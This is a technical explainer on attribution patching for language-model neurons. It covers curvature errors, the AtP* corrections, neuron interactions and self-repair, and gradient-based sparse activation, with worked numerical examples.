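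Ali and colleagues report scoring all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B in 4.68 seconds per example, or about 98,000 neurons per second. That is far too fast for a separate run per neuron, which suggests, as it did for knowledge neurons, that the scores come from changing many neurons at once. This may matter less here, because they remove hundreds or thousands of neurons from a layer together, so a share of a joint effect is closer to what they need.

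## When the first-order estimate is wrong for a single neuron

A single gradient can predict a neuron's ablation effect exactly or miss it altogether, depending on how the target responds between the baseline and the actual activation. Let $f(v)$ again be the target when we set the neuron's activation to $v$, with an actual activation of $a$ and a baseline of zero. If $f$ is smooth enough to have a second derivative, Taylor's theorem gives

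$$f(a) - f(0) = a f'(a) - \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 f''(\xi)$$

for some value $\xi$ between 0 and $a$. The left side is the neuron's effect under zero ablation, and $a f'(a)$ is its activation-times-gradient score. The last term is the error, so the score exceeds the effect by exactly $\tfrac{1}{2}a^2 f''(\xi)$. With any other baseline $a'$, the size of the step is $a - a'$ instead of $a$.

The second derivative measures curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The error also grows with the square of the step. If the curvature is constant, replacing an activation of 6 with zero gives an error 144 times as large as replacing it with 5.5. The effect itself is only about 12 times as large if the slope is fairly steady. A baseline from a closely matched prompt therefore often suits a gradient method better than zero does.

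A researcher can't use the formula to calculate the error in advance, because $\xi$ is unknown. The formula also doesn't cover ReLU, which has a kink where the second derivative doesn't exist. With or without a kink, the true effect is the step multiplied by the average slope along it, while the score is the step multiplied by the slope at the actual activation. The score is too large when the target is steeper there than on average, and too small when it is flatter.

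### Later activation functions

A neuron's own activation function needn't cause error. Kramár and colleagues score the neuron's value after the activation function because this makes the target closer to a linear function of the neuron. The activation functions of later neurons can still cause error.

In the earlier example with neurons A and B, A's score was too high because B responded over only part of the step. A's score can also be too low when A keeps B inactive. Suppose B has an activation of $\text{ReLU}(1 - a_A)$ and subtracts 3 from the logit per unit of activation. When A's activation is 2, B is off and a small change in A leaves it off, so A's score is zero. But removing A raises B's activation to 1, which lowers the logit by 3.

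Smooth functions such as Swish reduce this problem but don't remove it. The slope of Swish is about 0.93 at an input of 1 and about −0.03 at an input of −5, so a strongly inactive neuron passes back a very weak gradient with the wrong sign. Gated neurons add another source of curvature because they multiply two factors. If both factors are proportional to A's activation (ignoring the Swish), B's activation grows with the square of A's. The slope of a square at any point is twice its average slope between zero and that point, so the score for this route is twice the true effect.

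Kramár and colleagues suggest a correction for the scores of connections between two neurons. The researcher estimates the change in the later neuron's input with a linear approximation, recomputes that neuron's activation exactly, and multiplies the change in activation by the gradient at that neuron. In the example with an inactive B, removing A raises B's input from −1 to 1, so the correction finds B's new activation of 1 and gives the right answer. But it requires a calculation for every pair of neurons.

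### Saturated probabilities

The choice of target can also introduce curvature. Suppose that the vocabulary has two tokens and $d$ is the difference between their logits. The first token's probability is

$$\sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

One neuron adds 1 to $d$ per unit of activation. In the first case below, its activation is 6 and the rest of the model contributes nothing, so the neuron raises the probability from 50% to 99.75%. In the second, its activation is 3 and the rest of the model contributes −6, so the neuron raises the probability from 0.25% to 4.7%.

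| Target | Likely token: true effect | Likely token: score | Unlikely token: true effect | Unlikely token: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Probability | 0.498 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.136 |
| Log-probability | 0.691 | 0.015 | 2.954 | 2.858 |

For the likely token, the probability is almost at its maximum, and its slope at $d = 6$ is only 0.0025. The score therefore misses nearly all of the neuron's effect. Using the log-probability doesn't help, because it has levelled off too.

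For the unlikely token, the probability has just begun to rise, so the slope at the end is steeper than average and the score is three times too large. The log-probability is nearly linear in this range, so its score is only about 3% too low. The score for the logit difference is exact in both cases because this target leaves out the final softmax.

Kramár and colleagues nevertheless used the negative log-probability of the correct token in their main experiments. They note that a logit difference might favour the gradient method because it is linear in the final logits. A logit difference also depends on the token chosen for comparison, and that comparison may not mean much if the text has several plausible continuations. In a brief check with attention components of the open model Pythia-12B, they saw little sign that their method depended on the choice of target.

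### Saturated attention

Every attention head uses a softmax to divide its attention among positions. If only one position's attention logit varies, the weight on that position follows the same function $\sigma$ as the probability above. Suppose a neuron at "France" raises that position's logit by 6, which raises the head's attention to it from 50% to 99.75%. The gradient estimates a change of 0.015 in the attention weight, but the actual change is 0.498.

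The neuron then gets almost no credit for directing the attention head to "France". Switching the target from a probability to a logit difference doesn't help, because the error comes from the attention softmax, which lies between the neuron and the logits.

### Normalisation

Normalisation adds curvature because removing a neuron changes the divisor. In the earlier example, one neuron supplied most of the residual vector, but most neurons supply far less. Suppose a neuron's contribution is at right angles to the rest of the residual vector and is a tenth as long as the whole vector. Removing it shortens the vector by 0.5%, so a logit that depends only on the rest of the vector grows by about 0.5%, whereas the score predicts about 1%.

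The factor of two arises as it does in the gated neuron, because the vector's length changes with the square of the neuron's activation. The relative error is large but the effect is tiny, so the error will seldom change which neurons rank highest. Neurons with very large output vectors, such as entropy neurons, are the likely exceptions.

Nanda suggested holding the normalisation divisor fixed during the backward pass when replacing large components such as the whole residual stream. Kramár and colleagues analysed this idea in a toy model that only normalises its input. Fixing the divisor gave a better estimate when the old and new vectors had the same length, and usually when the angle between them was more than 60 degrees. The estimate was mostly worse when the two vectors were close together. Changing one neuron moves the residual stream only slightly, so this suggests letting the gradient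 pass through the normalisation, although Kramár and colleagues didn't test this in a language model.

### Effects that nearly cancel

A neuron can raise the target by one route and lower it by another. Suppose that neuron A adds 2 to a logit per unit of activation, while a later neuron B has an activation of $\text{ReLU}(a - 1)$ and subtracts 2 per unit:

$$f(a) = 2a - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a-1).$$

When A's activation is 3, it adds 6 directly and causes B to subtract 4, so the logit is 2. Without A the logit is 0, so A's true effect is 2. But the two slopes cancel at that activation, so the score is $3 \times (2 - 2) = 0$.

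The gradient gives the correct direct effect, but it gives −6 instead of −4 for the indirect effect through B, because the estimate extends B's response all the way down to zero. When two large effects nearly cancel, a small relative error in one of them can be as large as the total. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives a total of 0.1.

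A low score can be correct in such cases. If later components fully compensate for the loss of a neuron, its total effect is zero, however large its direct effect is.

### The two corrections in AtP\*

AtP\* (AtP is short for attribution patching), the modified score from Kramár and colleagues, adds a correction for saturated attention and another for cancellation.

The attention correction applies to *queries* and *keys*, the vectors that determine a head's attention logits. Each position has both, and the logit for attending from one position to another depends on the dot product of the first position's query with the second's key. For queries, the correction works as follows:

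1. Run the model on the original prompt, and store the keys, the attention weights and the gradient of the target with respect to those weights.
2. Run the model on the second prompt and store its queries.
3. Combine the new queries with the original keys, and compute the attention weights that result.
4. Multiply the change in each weight by its gradient and add up the products.

The calculation handles the softmax exactly and uses a linear approximation only for what comes after it. If moving a head's attention entirely from one position to another raises the target by 4, and the original query raises the relevant weight from 0.5 to 0.9975, the corrected estimate is 1.99, while the ordinary estimate would be 0.06.

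Replacing a key changes one attention logit for each query that can attend to it. Because the other weights keep their proportions to one another, Kramár and colleagues avoid recomputing every weight separately. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

On a prompt about cities and countries, this correction accounted for most of the improvement in the scores of Pythia-12B's attention components. It doesn't help with MLP neurons because it scores only queries and keys. If a neuron acts through saturated attention in a later layer, its score still relies on the faulty gradient.

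The correction for cancellation, *GradDrop*, does apply to neurons. It blocks the gradient at one layer at a time, so that any route through that layer's attention block or MLP no longer counts, and scores every neuron again. If $s_u^{(\ell)}$ is neuron $u$'s score with layer $\ell$ blocked in a model with $L$ layers, the new score is

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|s_u^{(\ell)}\right|.$$

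The divisor is $L-1$ because blocking a neuron's own layer always gives it a score of zero. In the example above, suppose A is in the first layer of a three-layer model, B is in the second, and the third has no influence. Blocking the first layer gives A a score of 0. Blocking the second removes B's response and gives A a score of 6. Blocking the third leaves A's ordinary score of 0 unchanged. The GradDrop score is $6/2 = 3$, compared with an ordinary score of 0 and a true effect of 2.

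In a 36-layer model with the same two neurons and no other influences, the score would be only $6/35 \approx 0.17$. GradDrop can therefore raise a neuron from the bottom of the ranking without estimating its effect well. Taking absolute values also discards the sign, so a researcher has to ablate the neuron to learn whether it raised or lowered the target. The method takes $L$ additional backward passes, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results.

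### How AtP\* performed on neurons

Kramár and colleagues tested AtP\* on Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. For neurons, they used these sets of prompts:

- a pair in which the model completes "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "Spain", and the second prompt has Beijing and China instead
- a pair of unrelated passages from a large text collection
- 100 pairs in which the model has to choose between "a" and "an", such as before "boat" and "apple"

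They counted the forward passes needed to find and verify the components with the largest true effects. Ordinary attribution patching did much better than methods that don't use gradients, such as ablating random subsets or fixed blocks of components, and AtP\* did better still. Both did only somewhat worse on the unrelated passages, which is a useful check because the city prompts differ in just one fact and might have been unusually easy.

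GradDrop's benefit for neurons was clearest in Pythia-12B on the city prompts. The ordinary score ranked several neurons with large true effects far too low, and GradDrop moved them much closer to their true ranks. To check whether cancellation was responsible, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0 for the three neurons they highlighted, compared with a median of 0.77 among components that had any direct effect.

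The first two ratios fit the explanation well because the direct effects were much larger than what remained after later layers had responded. The third neuron had no direct effect, so a conflict between direct and indirect effects can't explain its low score. GradDrop may have separated two indirect routes that cancelled each other.

GradDrop helped less when scores were averaged over many prompts, because cancellation depends on the prompt and a neuron's score rarely cancels on all of them. The AtP\* paper recommends AtP\* for a single pair of prompts, but the ordinary score for neurons over a whole set of pairs.

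These tests measured how well the methods found the most important components. They didn't measure how closely the scores matched the effect sizes, or count the neurons that ranked too high, since verification would remove those. The method also did noticeably worse at finding attention components when the researchers copied activations from the original run into the run on the second prompt, and they had no satisfactory explanation for this.

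### Checking for neurons that the scores missed

AtP\* can still miss neurons with large effects. Kramár and colleagues therefore added a statistical check that sets an upper limit on the effect of any component the researcher hasn't verified:

1. Set aside the highest-scoring components, such as the top 1,024, for individual ablation.
2. Choose a random subset of the rest, replace all its activations at once, and record the change in the target. Repeat this many times.
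3. For each component, compare the average change for subsets that included it with the average for subsets that didn't. The difference estimates the component's own effect.
4. Use the variation between subsets to find the largest effect that the data can't rule out for any of these components.

Suppose the difference for one neuron is 0.1, with a standard error of 0.05. An effect of 0.4 would be six standard errors above that estimate, so the researcher can be fairly sure that the neuron's effect is smaller than 0.4.

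The subsets in their experiments contained 1% or 3% of the components on average. Each run provides information about every component, so the check takes far fewer runs than ablating them one at a time. It assumes that the effects in a subset are roughly additive. If pairs of components interact, the estimate for each component is off by its total interaction with the others multiplied by the fraction of components in the subset. This is one reason to keep the subsets small.

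### Estimating the curvature

AtP\* corrects particular causes of error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, try to estimate the error term itself. They compute the second derivative of the target at the actual activation and use it in place of the unknown $f''(\xi)$:

$$f(a)-f(0) \approx a f'(a) - \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 f''(a).$$

They also divide the size of the correction by the size of the score. A ratio near zero suggests the score is trustworthy, while a ratio around 1 or above means curvature could greatly change the score or reverse its sign.

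For the probability $\sigma(a)$ at $a = 6$, the score is 0.015 and the correction adds 0.044. Their ratio is about 3, which correctly marks the score as unreliable. But the corrected estimate, 0.059, is still far below the true effect of 0.498, because the function is so flat at $a = 6$ that its curvature is small too.

To reduce the error, Zhang and Wang divide the path into several steps and correct the estimate at each one. With two steps, the estimate in this example is 0.338, and with five it is 0.488. Averaging ordinary gradients at the same five points, as Integrated Gradients does, would give 0.349. Under their smoothness assumptions, using $K$ steps divides the upper bound on the remaining error by $K^2$. They report that five steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B.

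The method can miss errors with ReLU, whose second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink. In the example where A's score was 8 and its true effect was 5, the correction at the actual activation would be zero, so the ratio would wrongly indicate that the score was exact. Zhang and Wang assume smooth functions such as GELU and Swish, which most current language models use.

Compute is a bigger obstacle for single neurons. Each component needs its own second derivative, which takes at least one more backward pass, so ablating the neuron takes less compute. The second-order correction may help explain why a score was wrong, but it seems a poor way to check individual neurons.

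Their finding about where the curvature comes from is more useful here. They compared the whole target's curvature with the activation function's curvature at the component. Across three model families, the target's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the activation function's, and the correlation between them was only 0.04. Correcting the scores with only the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

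Zhang and Wang argue that this is why earlier fixes, including AtP\*, are incomplete. The criticism fits the attention correction, which deals only with the softmax immediately after a query or key. It fits GradDrop less well, which is meant to expose conflicts between routes through later layers. Other researchers have instead changed how backpropagation treats some of these nonlinear steps.

### Correcting many scores from a few measurements

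Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, correct the first-order scores without second derivatives. They noticed that on a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign, so a researcher can measure the errors of a small sample and use them to adjust the other scores.

For neurons, their method uses 256 exact measurements per layer. Some go to a sample spread evenly across neurons with high, middling and low scores. The rest go to the neurons with the largest scores, whose exact effects replace their estimates. The researcher then adds the sample's median error to the score of every unmeasured neuron. If five sampled errors were −0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.40, the adjustment would be 0.03. Using the median prevents the 0.40 error from distorting all the other scores.

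They tested this on Gemma 2 9B by having it complete facts, match verbs to their subjects, and work out which person a sentence refers to. The average error across neurons was 17% to 26% lower than when they spent the same computing time only verifying the largest scores. They report that the gains carry over to larger models, up to Qwen3-32B.

This improvement is of limited help in finding important neurons, because it adds the same amount to every unmeasured score and so leaves their signed order unchanged. It is more useful when the sizes of the estimates matter across a whole layer.

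Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. In an illustration with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and the errors on one set of prompts strongly predicted those on another. Zhang and colleagues used this pattern to correct the average effects of attention heads in two Qwen models. They measured the errors on some prompts, and the resulting corrections reduced the error on new factual prompts by 75% to 79%. Zhang and colleagues didn't apply this version of the correction to MLP neurons.

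### How linear neurons are in practice

The examples above show how badly the score can fail, but not how often. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, examined this by changing the activations of randomly chosen neurons and recording the probability of the correct answer. They tested seven models on factual questions with one-token answers, such as what the capital of Japan is.

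They shifted each activation by amounts from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.2 and calculated, for every neuron, the correlation between the shift and the change in probability. The average correlation was high even over the full range, and higher for smaller shifts. They called a neuron linear if the absolute correlation was at least 0.95 for shifts between −2 and 2. In six of the models, more than 92% of the sampled neurons were linear by this standard, while in Qwen2.5 7B, 65.5% were.

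The result also held for influential neurons. Among the 100 neurons with the largest gradients on each prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that 93.9% were linear in Llama 2 7B and 87.6% in the larger of two BERT models.

This supports the first-order estimate, but considerable curvature is possible even with a correlation of 0.95. Suppose shifting the activation by $x$ changes the target by $x + 0.3x^2$. Over the range from −2 to 2, the correlation is about 0.95, so the neuron would count as linear. Yet raising its activation by 2 increases the target by 3.2, while lowering it by 2 decreases the target by only 0.8. The range also matters, because setting an activation of 6 to zero takes a step three times as large as the largest in this test.

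Zhao and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each neuron's measurements and called its slope the *neuron empirical gradient*. They compared it with the gradient from backpropagation. Ignoring signs, the two had an average correlation of 0.961. With signs included, the average was −0.429. They found that multiplying the computed gradient by the sign of the neuron's activation gave much better estimates, and named this method *NeurGrad*:

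| Model | Linear neurons | Correlation of measured slope with gradient | Correlation of measured slope with NeurGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 92.0% | −0.89 | 1.00 |
| BERT large | 92.1% | −0.93 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 94.8% | −0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 7B | 96.6% | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.5% | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.4% | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 70B | 92.1% | 0.03 | 1.00 |

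The disagreement about signs is puzzling. If the experiment adds a small amount to an activation, the slope should match the gradient, including its sign. Zhao and colleagues explain the linearity with a first-order Taylor expansion, in which the slope equals the gradient.

One possible explanation is that their program increased the magnitude of each activation instead of its value, so that a positive shift changed −3 to −4. This would reverse the slope for every neuron with a negative activation, which is what the NeurGrad formula corrects. It would also fit the pattern across models. In BERT, inactive GELU neurons have slightly negative activations, so most slopes would reverse. The activations of Llama's gated neurons can have either sign, so many slopes would reverse and many would not.

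If this explanation is right, the results aren't evidence against the activation-times-gradient score. With a baseline of zero, the score equals the size of the activation multiplied by NeurGrad, because the sign of the activation is already part of the product. If the shifts were ordinary additions, the score would often have the wrong sign for neurons with negative activations. Ablating a few such neurons would settle the question.

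A 2026 forum post describes a short exploratory experiment with larger changes, including one that shows how the estimate can have the wrong sign. The experiment used Gemma 2 2B and the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A second prompt replaced Dallas with San Francisco, so its answer was "Sacramento". The experiment ranked neurons in layer 19 by their score, using the difference between their activations on the two prompts, and copied the top-ranked neurons' activations from the second prompt into the first.

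The scores predicted that the logit of "Sacramento" would rise by 7.70 relative to that of "Austin". The actual rise was 5.71, so the prediction was about 35% too high. One neuron accounted for 70% to 80% of the predicted change. The neurons picked out by the ranking therefore had a strong influence on the answer. Since the experiment changed several neurons together, the overestimate may come partly from interactions between them.

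The post also describes a neuron in layer 18 with a strongly negative activation at "is". Raising the activation by 0.25 to 2 slightly increased the logit of "Austin" relative to "the", but setting the activation to zero, a larger change in the same direction, reduced the difference. The slope near the actual activation therefore gives the wrong sign for the effect of ablation. The changes were small, roughly 0.1 to 0.15, and this is one neuron from an experiment of about 20 hours. The example shows that such reversals can happen in a real model, but not how common they are.

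## When neurons act together

Even if each neuron's score exactly matched the effect of removing it, the scores might not predict the effect of removing several neurons at once. Suppose the target is the product of two activations, $f = ab$, with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$. Removing either neuron lowers the target from 6 to 0, so each has an effect of 6. Removing both also has an effect of 6, but the two separate effects add up to 12.

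### The cross term

Let $d_a = a - a'$ and $d_b = b - b'$ be the neurons' distances from their baselines, and let subscripts on $f$ stand for derivatives. A second-order Taylor expansion around the actual activations gives

$$f(a,b)-f(a',b') \approx d_a f_a + d_b f_b - \tfrac12 d_a^2 f_{aa} - \tfrac12 d_b^2 f_{bb} - d_a d_b f_{ab}.$$

The first two terms are the activation-times-gradient scores, and the next two correct each score for the neuron's own curvature. The last term, the *cross term*, contains $f_{ab}$, the rate at which one neuron's gradient changes as the other neuron's activation changes. In the example, both scores are 6, the curvature terms are zero and $f_{ab}$ is 1. The cross term therefore subtracts $2 \times 3 = 6$, which leaves the correct total of 6.

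If we remove only neuron A, $d_b$ is zero and the cross term disappears, so even an exact ablation of each neuron by itself can't reveal that term. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) splits the expansion into the same kinds of terms and uses weights to divide each cross term between its two units.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, define the interaction between two units without any approximation. If $\Delta_{ab}$ is the effect of removing both, it is

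$$I_{ab} = \Delta_{ab} - \Delta_a - \Delta_b,$$

which is −6 in the example. Larger sets also have interactions among three or more units, so ten neurons have 45 pairwise interactions and 1,013 in total. The neurons of Llama 3.1 8B form about 105 billion pairs at a single token position.

*Explaining Explanations* (2020) scores interactions between pairs of inputs with Integrated Hessians, which applies Integrated Gradients to the scores that Integrated Gradients produces. In a model that classifies sentiment, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction in "not bad", although "bad" is negative by itself. There are far too many neurons to score every pair of them this way.

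However, a researcher can estimate one neuron's interactions with all the others in its layer by removing that neuron and backpropagating again. Each other neuron's score changes by approximately $d_a d_b f_{ab}$, the size of the two neurons' cross term. In the example, neuron B's score falls from 6 to 0 when A is removed.

### Redundancy, joint need and compensation

The table below shows four ways two neurons can combine. Neuron A has an activation of 1 in every row. Neuron B does too, except in the last row, where B is a later neuron that stays off unless A's activation falls below 0.9. All baselines are zero.

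| Relation | Target | Scores of A and B | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $a+b$ | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Joint need | $ab$ | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Redundancy | $\min(1,a+b)$ | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Compensation | $a+0.7b$, where $b=\text{ReLU}(0.9-a)$ | 1 and 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 1 |

In these examples, independent neurons and jointly needed ones have the same scores, and removing one neuron at a time has the same effects, so we have to remove both neurons together to distinguish the two cases. In the redundant pair, also used as an example for Integrated Gradients, either neuron is enough on its own, so removing just one has no effect.

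*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls the first three relations ADDER, AND and OR gates, and shows that the direction of an experiment determines which gates it can find. Overwriting activations in the original run finds every part of an AND gate, because removing any part breaks it, but it can miss an OR gate. Copying original activations into an altered run finds every part of an OR gate, because any one part is enough to restore it, but it can miss an AND gate, where restoring one part alone has no effect. Both directions find ADDER gates.

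This also affects which neurons belong in a set. A set is faithful if the behaviour survives when a researcher ablates everything outside it. The smallest fully faithful set needs every part of each AND gate but only one part of each OR gate. The smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour needs every part of each OR gate but only one part of each AND gate. Both sets need all the ADDER parts.

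In the compensation row, the target as a function of A's activation is

$$f(a) = a + 0.7\,\text{ReLU}(0.9-a).$$

At $a = 1$, B is off and the slope is 1, so A's score is 1. Removing A raises B's activation to 0.9, which adds 0.63 to the target. The target therefore falls from 1 to 0.63, and the true effect of removing A is 0.37. If the researcher also holds B at zero, the target falls by 1, which matches A's score.

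The problem is again that B is off in the ordinary run. If A's activation were 0.8, B's would already be 0.1 and the slope would be $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$. The score would be 0.24, and removing A would lower the target by the same amount, from 0.87 to 0.63.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes a form of compensation that needs no backup component. An early component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later component subtracts $0.7x$ in response. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. A gradient includes the later component's response, so it gives the correct effect of $0.3x$. Compensation is therefore a serious problem for gradient scores mainly when later components switch on or change their behaviour sharply after a removal.

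### Self-repair in language models

Researchers call compensation after an ablation *self-repair*. It caused the mismatch that McGrath and colleagues found between direct and total effects. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced each layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts.

In two examples, ablating an attention layer caused attention layer 20 to raise the answer's logit more. Some late MLPs that had been lowering that logit also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit and were roughly proportional to the loss. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit between the layer's direct effect and the later response explained 92% of the variance.

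Whole layers are large units, so Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They measured self-repair as a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit minus the drop in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Averaged over a million tokens, Pythia-1B partly compensated for the ablation of many individual heads in its later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's own direct effect, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

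Part of the response came from the final normalisation, because removing a head usually shortens the residual vector, which reduces the divisor. If the remaining contributions give a logit of 15, scaling them up by 2% adds 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this effect made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They consider the figure rough, partly because they had to cap extreme values.

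After an attention head was ablated, a few MLP neurons often accounted for much of the remaining compensation. For one head in Llama 7B, the neuron that compensated most, one of 11,008 in its layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. These neurons had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation. But they differed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens.

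Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested more directly whether such responses are already present in the ordinary run. They asked four models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad et al. moved these neurons' activations in steps from their values on a statement to their values on its opposite, and measured how the contributions of 81 later units changed, including MLP neurons and parts of attention heads.

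For 68 of the 81 units, the contribution rose or fell roughly linearly. Of these, 52 opposed the main neurons' signal and 16 passed it on. Lines fitted to three of the steps also predicted the steps in between fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the opposition is always there and that an ablation only releases it. They attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation, but their intervention often reverses a signal instead of deleting it, so it doesn't necessarily shorten the residual vector as Rushing and Nanda's did.

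If most compensation is this regular, a gradient should capture most of it. However, the study covers only one task with a one-word answer, and the researchers selected units whose output vectors promote or suppress words related to truth. The response is also linear only between the activations for the two statements. Setting a neuron to zero can move its activation well outside that range, where the response levels off.

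Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found opposition of this kind in unaltered runs. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to write a vector that partly reversed the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between the two was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. The size of the correction was roughly proportional to what the previous layer had added. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the pattern.

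Gong and colleagues provide the best evidence for backups that switch on when other components are removed. In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads help complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing all three lowered the logit difference between the names only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads compensated, and their combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the three heads but held the other eight at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

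The eight heads were therefore already somewhat active. Ahmad and colleagues found that, on the same task, seven of the ten heads they could test responded linearly. Real backups may often fall between a neuron that is fully off and one that always responds in proportion, in which case a gradient would capture part of the compensation.

### Does a compensated neuron contribute?

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a large direct effect and no total effect is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. Philosophers have long discussed similar cases. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011) describes a network in which one unit, Gen, makes another, Pvt, fire. If Gen hadn't fired, a third unit, Maj, would have made Pvt fire anyway. Gen seems to be the cause, even though changing it makes no difference to whether Pvt fires.

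This is *preemption*, in which one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it otherwise. In *overdetermination*, several sufficient causes operate together, as in the redundancy row of the table. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) treats backup heads and the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues found as cases of preemption, and argues that intervening on one component at a time systematically misses redundant causes.

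McGrath and colleagues suggest using theories of *actual causality*, which try to define what caused an event on a particular occasion. One of these, by Halpern and Pearl, lets us hold some variables at their actual values while changing others, as *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) explains. In the compensation example, if we hold the backup at its actual value of zero and remove neuron A, the target falls from 1 to 0. A therefore counts as a cause, even though ordinary ablation shows an effect of only 0.37.

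Holding later components fixed is less convincing when they were already responding to the neuron. If A adds $x$ and this causes B to subtract $0.7x$, the subtraction is one of A's effects, so a net contribution of $0.3x$ seems right. Activation times gradient gives 1 for the neuron with the inactive backup and $0.3x$ for the neuron with the active opponent. So it can measure contribution reasonably well even where it predicts the effect of ablation poorly. But it gives zero to both redundant neurons, although together they produced the whole output.

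A researcher can also leave out later responses. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) blocked the gradient through all other MLPs when scoring a neuron, so only routes through attention and the residual stream counted. The paper repeated the scoring for Pythia-1B with those MLPs included and again found that the circuit became sparser.

### Switching off most of a model's neurons

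Interactions matter most when researchers remove a large share of the neurons. Song, Yin and colleagues do this in *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models* to reduce the computation and memory needed for text generation. For each generated token, they score every neuron and attention head separately, using the log-probability of the next token as the target and zero as the baseline. They then switch off those with the lowest scores in each layer.

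All the scores come from a run with every neuron on. Switching off neurons in an early layer changes the activations and gradients in later layers, so the original ranking of neurons there may no longer be right. Suppose two neurons in a later layer have scores of 1 and 2, and the plan is to switch off the first because its score is lower. If switching off a neuron in an earlier layer changes the scores to 3 and 2, following the plan would remove the neuron with the higher score. Song and colleagues define the error from the earlier neuron as the difference between the two new scores, which is 1 here.

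Recalculating the scores after treating each layer would avoid much of the problem, but it takes many more passes for every token. They instead derive an upper limit on the error and add half of it to the score of neuron $i$:

$$s_i + \tfrac12\,|a_i|\sqrt{\sum_k\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_k}\right)^2},$$

where the sum runs over the neurons in the same layer. The factor of one half comes from Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, in which the average error was 0.467 of the limit. The correction makes the method less likely to switch off a strongly active neuron.

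The derivation makes two strong assumptions. The first is that switching off a neuron doesn't change the gradients in its own layer, which rules out cross terms within that layer. The second is that the later layer's activations are a linear function of the earlier layer's, even though nonlinearity causes the problem.

They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that the models answered in their own words. They measured the answers with BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences an answer shares with a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100. With only 40% of neurons and heads active, the results were as follows:

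| Model | Everything active | Chosen by activation size | Chosen by activation times gradient | Chosen by corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 33.9 | 23.5 | 21.0 | 28.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.52 | 11.97 | 3.59 | 21.66 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.72 | 5.57 | 0.94 | 5.63 |
| MobiLlama 0.5B | 5.45 | 2.33 | 1.04 | 4.48 |

Activation times gradient did worse than activation size in all four models, the opposite of what usually happens in experiments that remove a few neurons. This may be partly because the method keeps the signs of the scores, so it switches off neurons with large negative scores before neurons that do nothing. But ranking by the absolute score didn't beat activation size in any model either.

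The corrected score's success is harder to explain. The square root in the formula is the same for every neuron in a layer, and at most three neurons can have gradients larger than half of it. For all the others, the correction is at least as large as the original score. In a layer of Phi-2, which has 10,240 neurons, the correction is about 50 times the original score for a neuron with a gradient of typical (root-mean-square) size. The formula should therefore rank neurons in nearly the same order as activation size does, yet the corrected score did much better than activation size in three of the models. The program may calculate the correction differently from the printed formula.

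Song and colleagues report that they can switch off up to 70% of neurons with less than 5% loss of accuracy. They seem to mean BLEU points, since Llama's score fell from 26.52 to 21.66, a loss of 4.86 points but 18% of the original score. Even in points, the claim doesn't quite hold for Gemma, which lost 5.43 points, about half its score, with 70% switched off.

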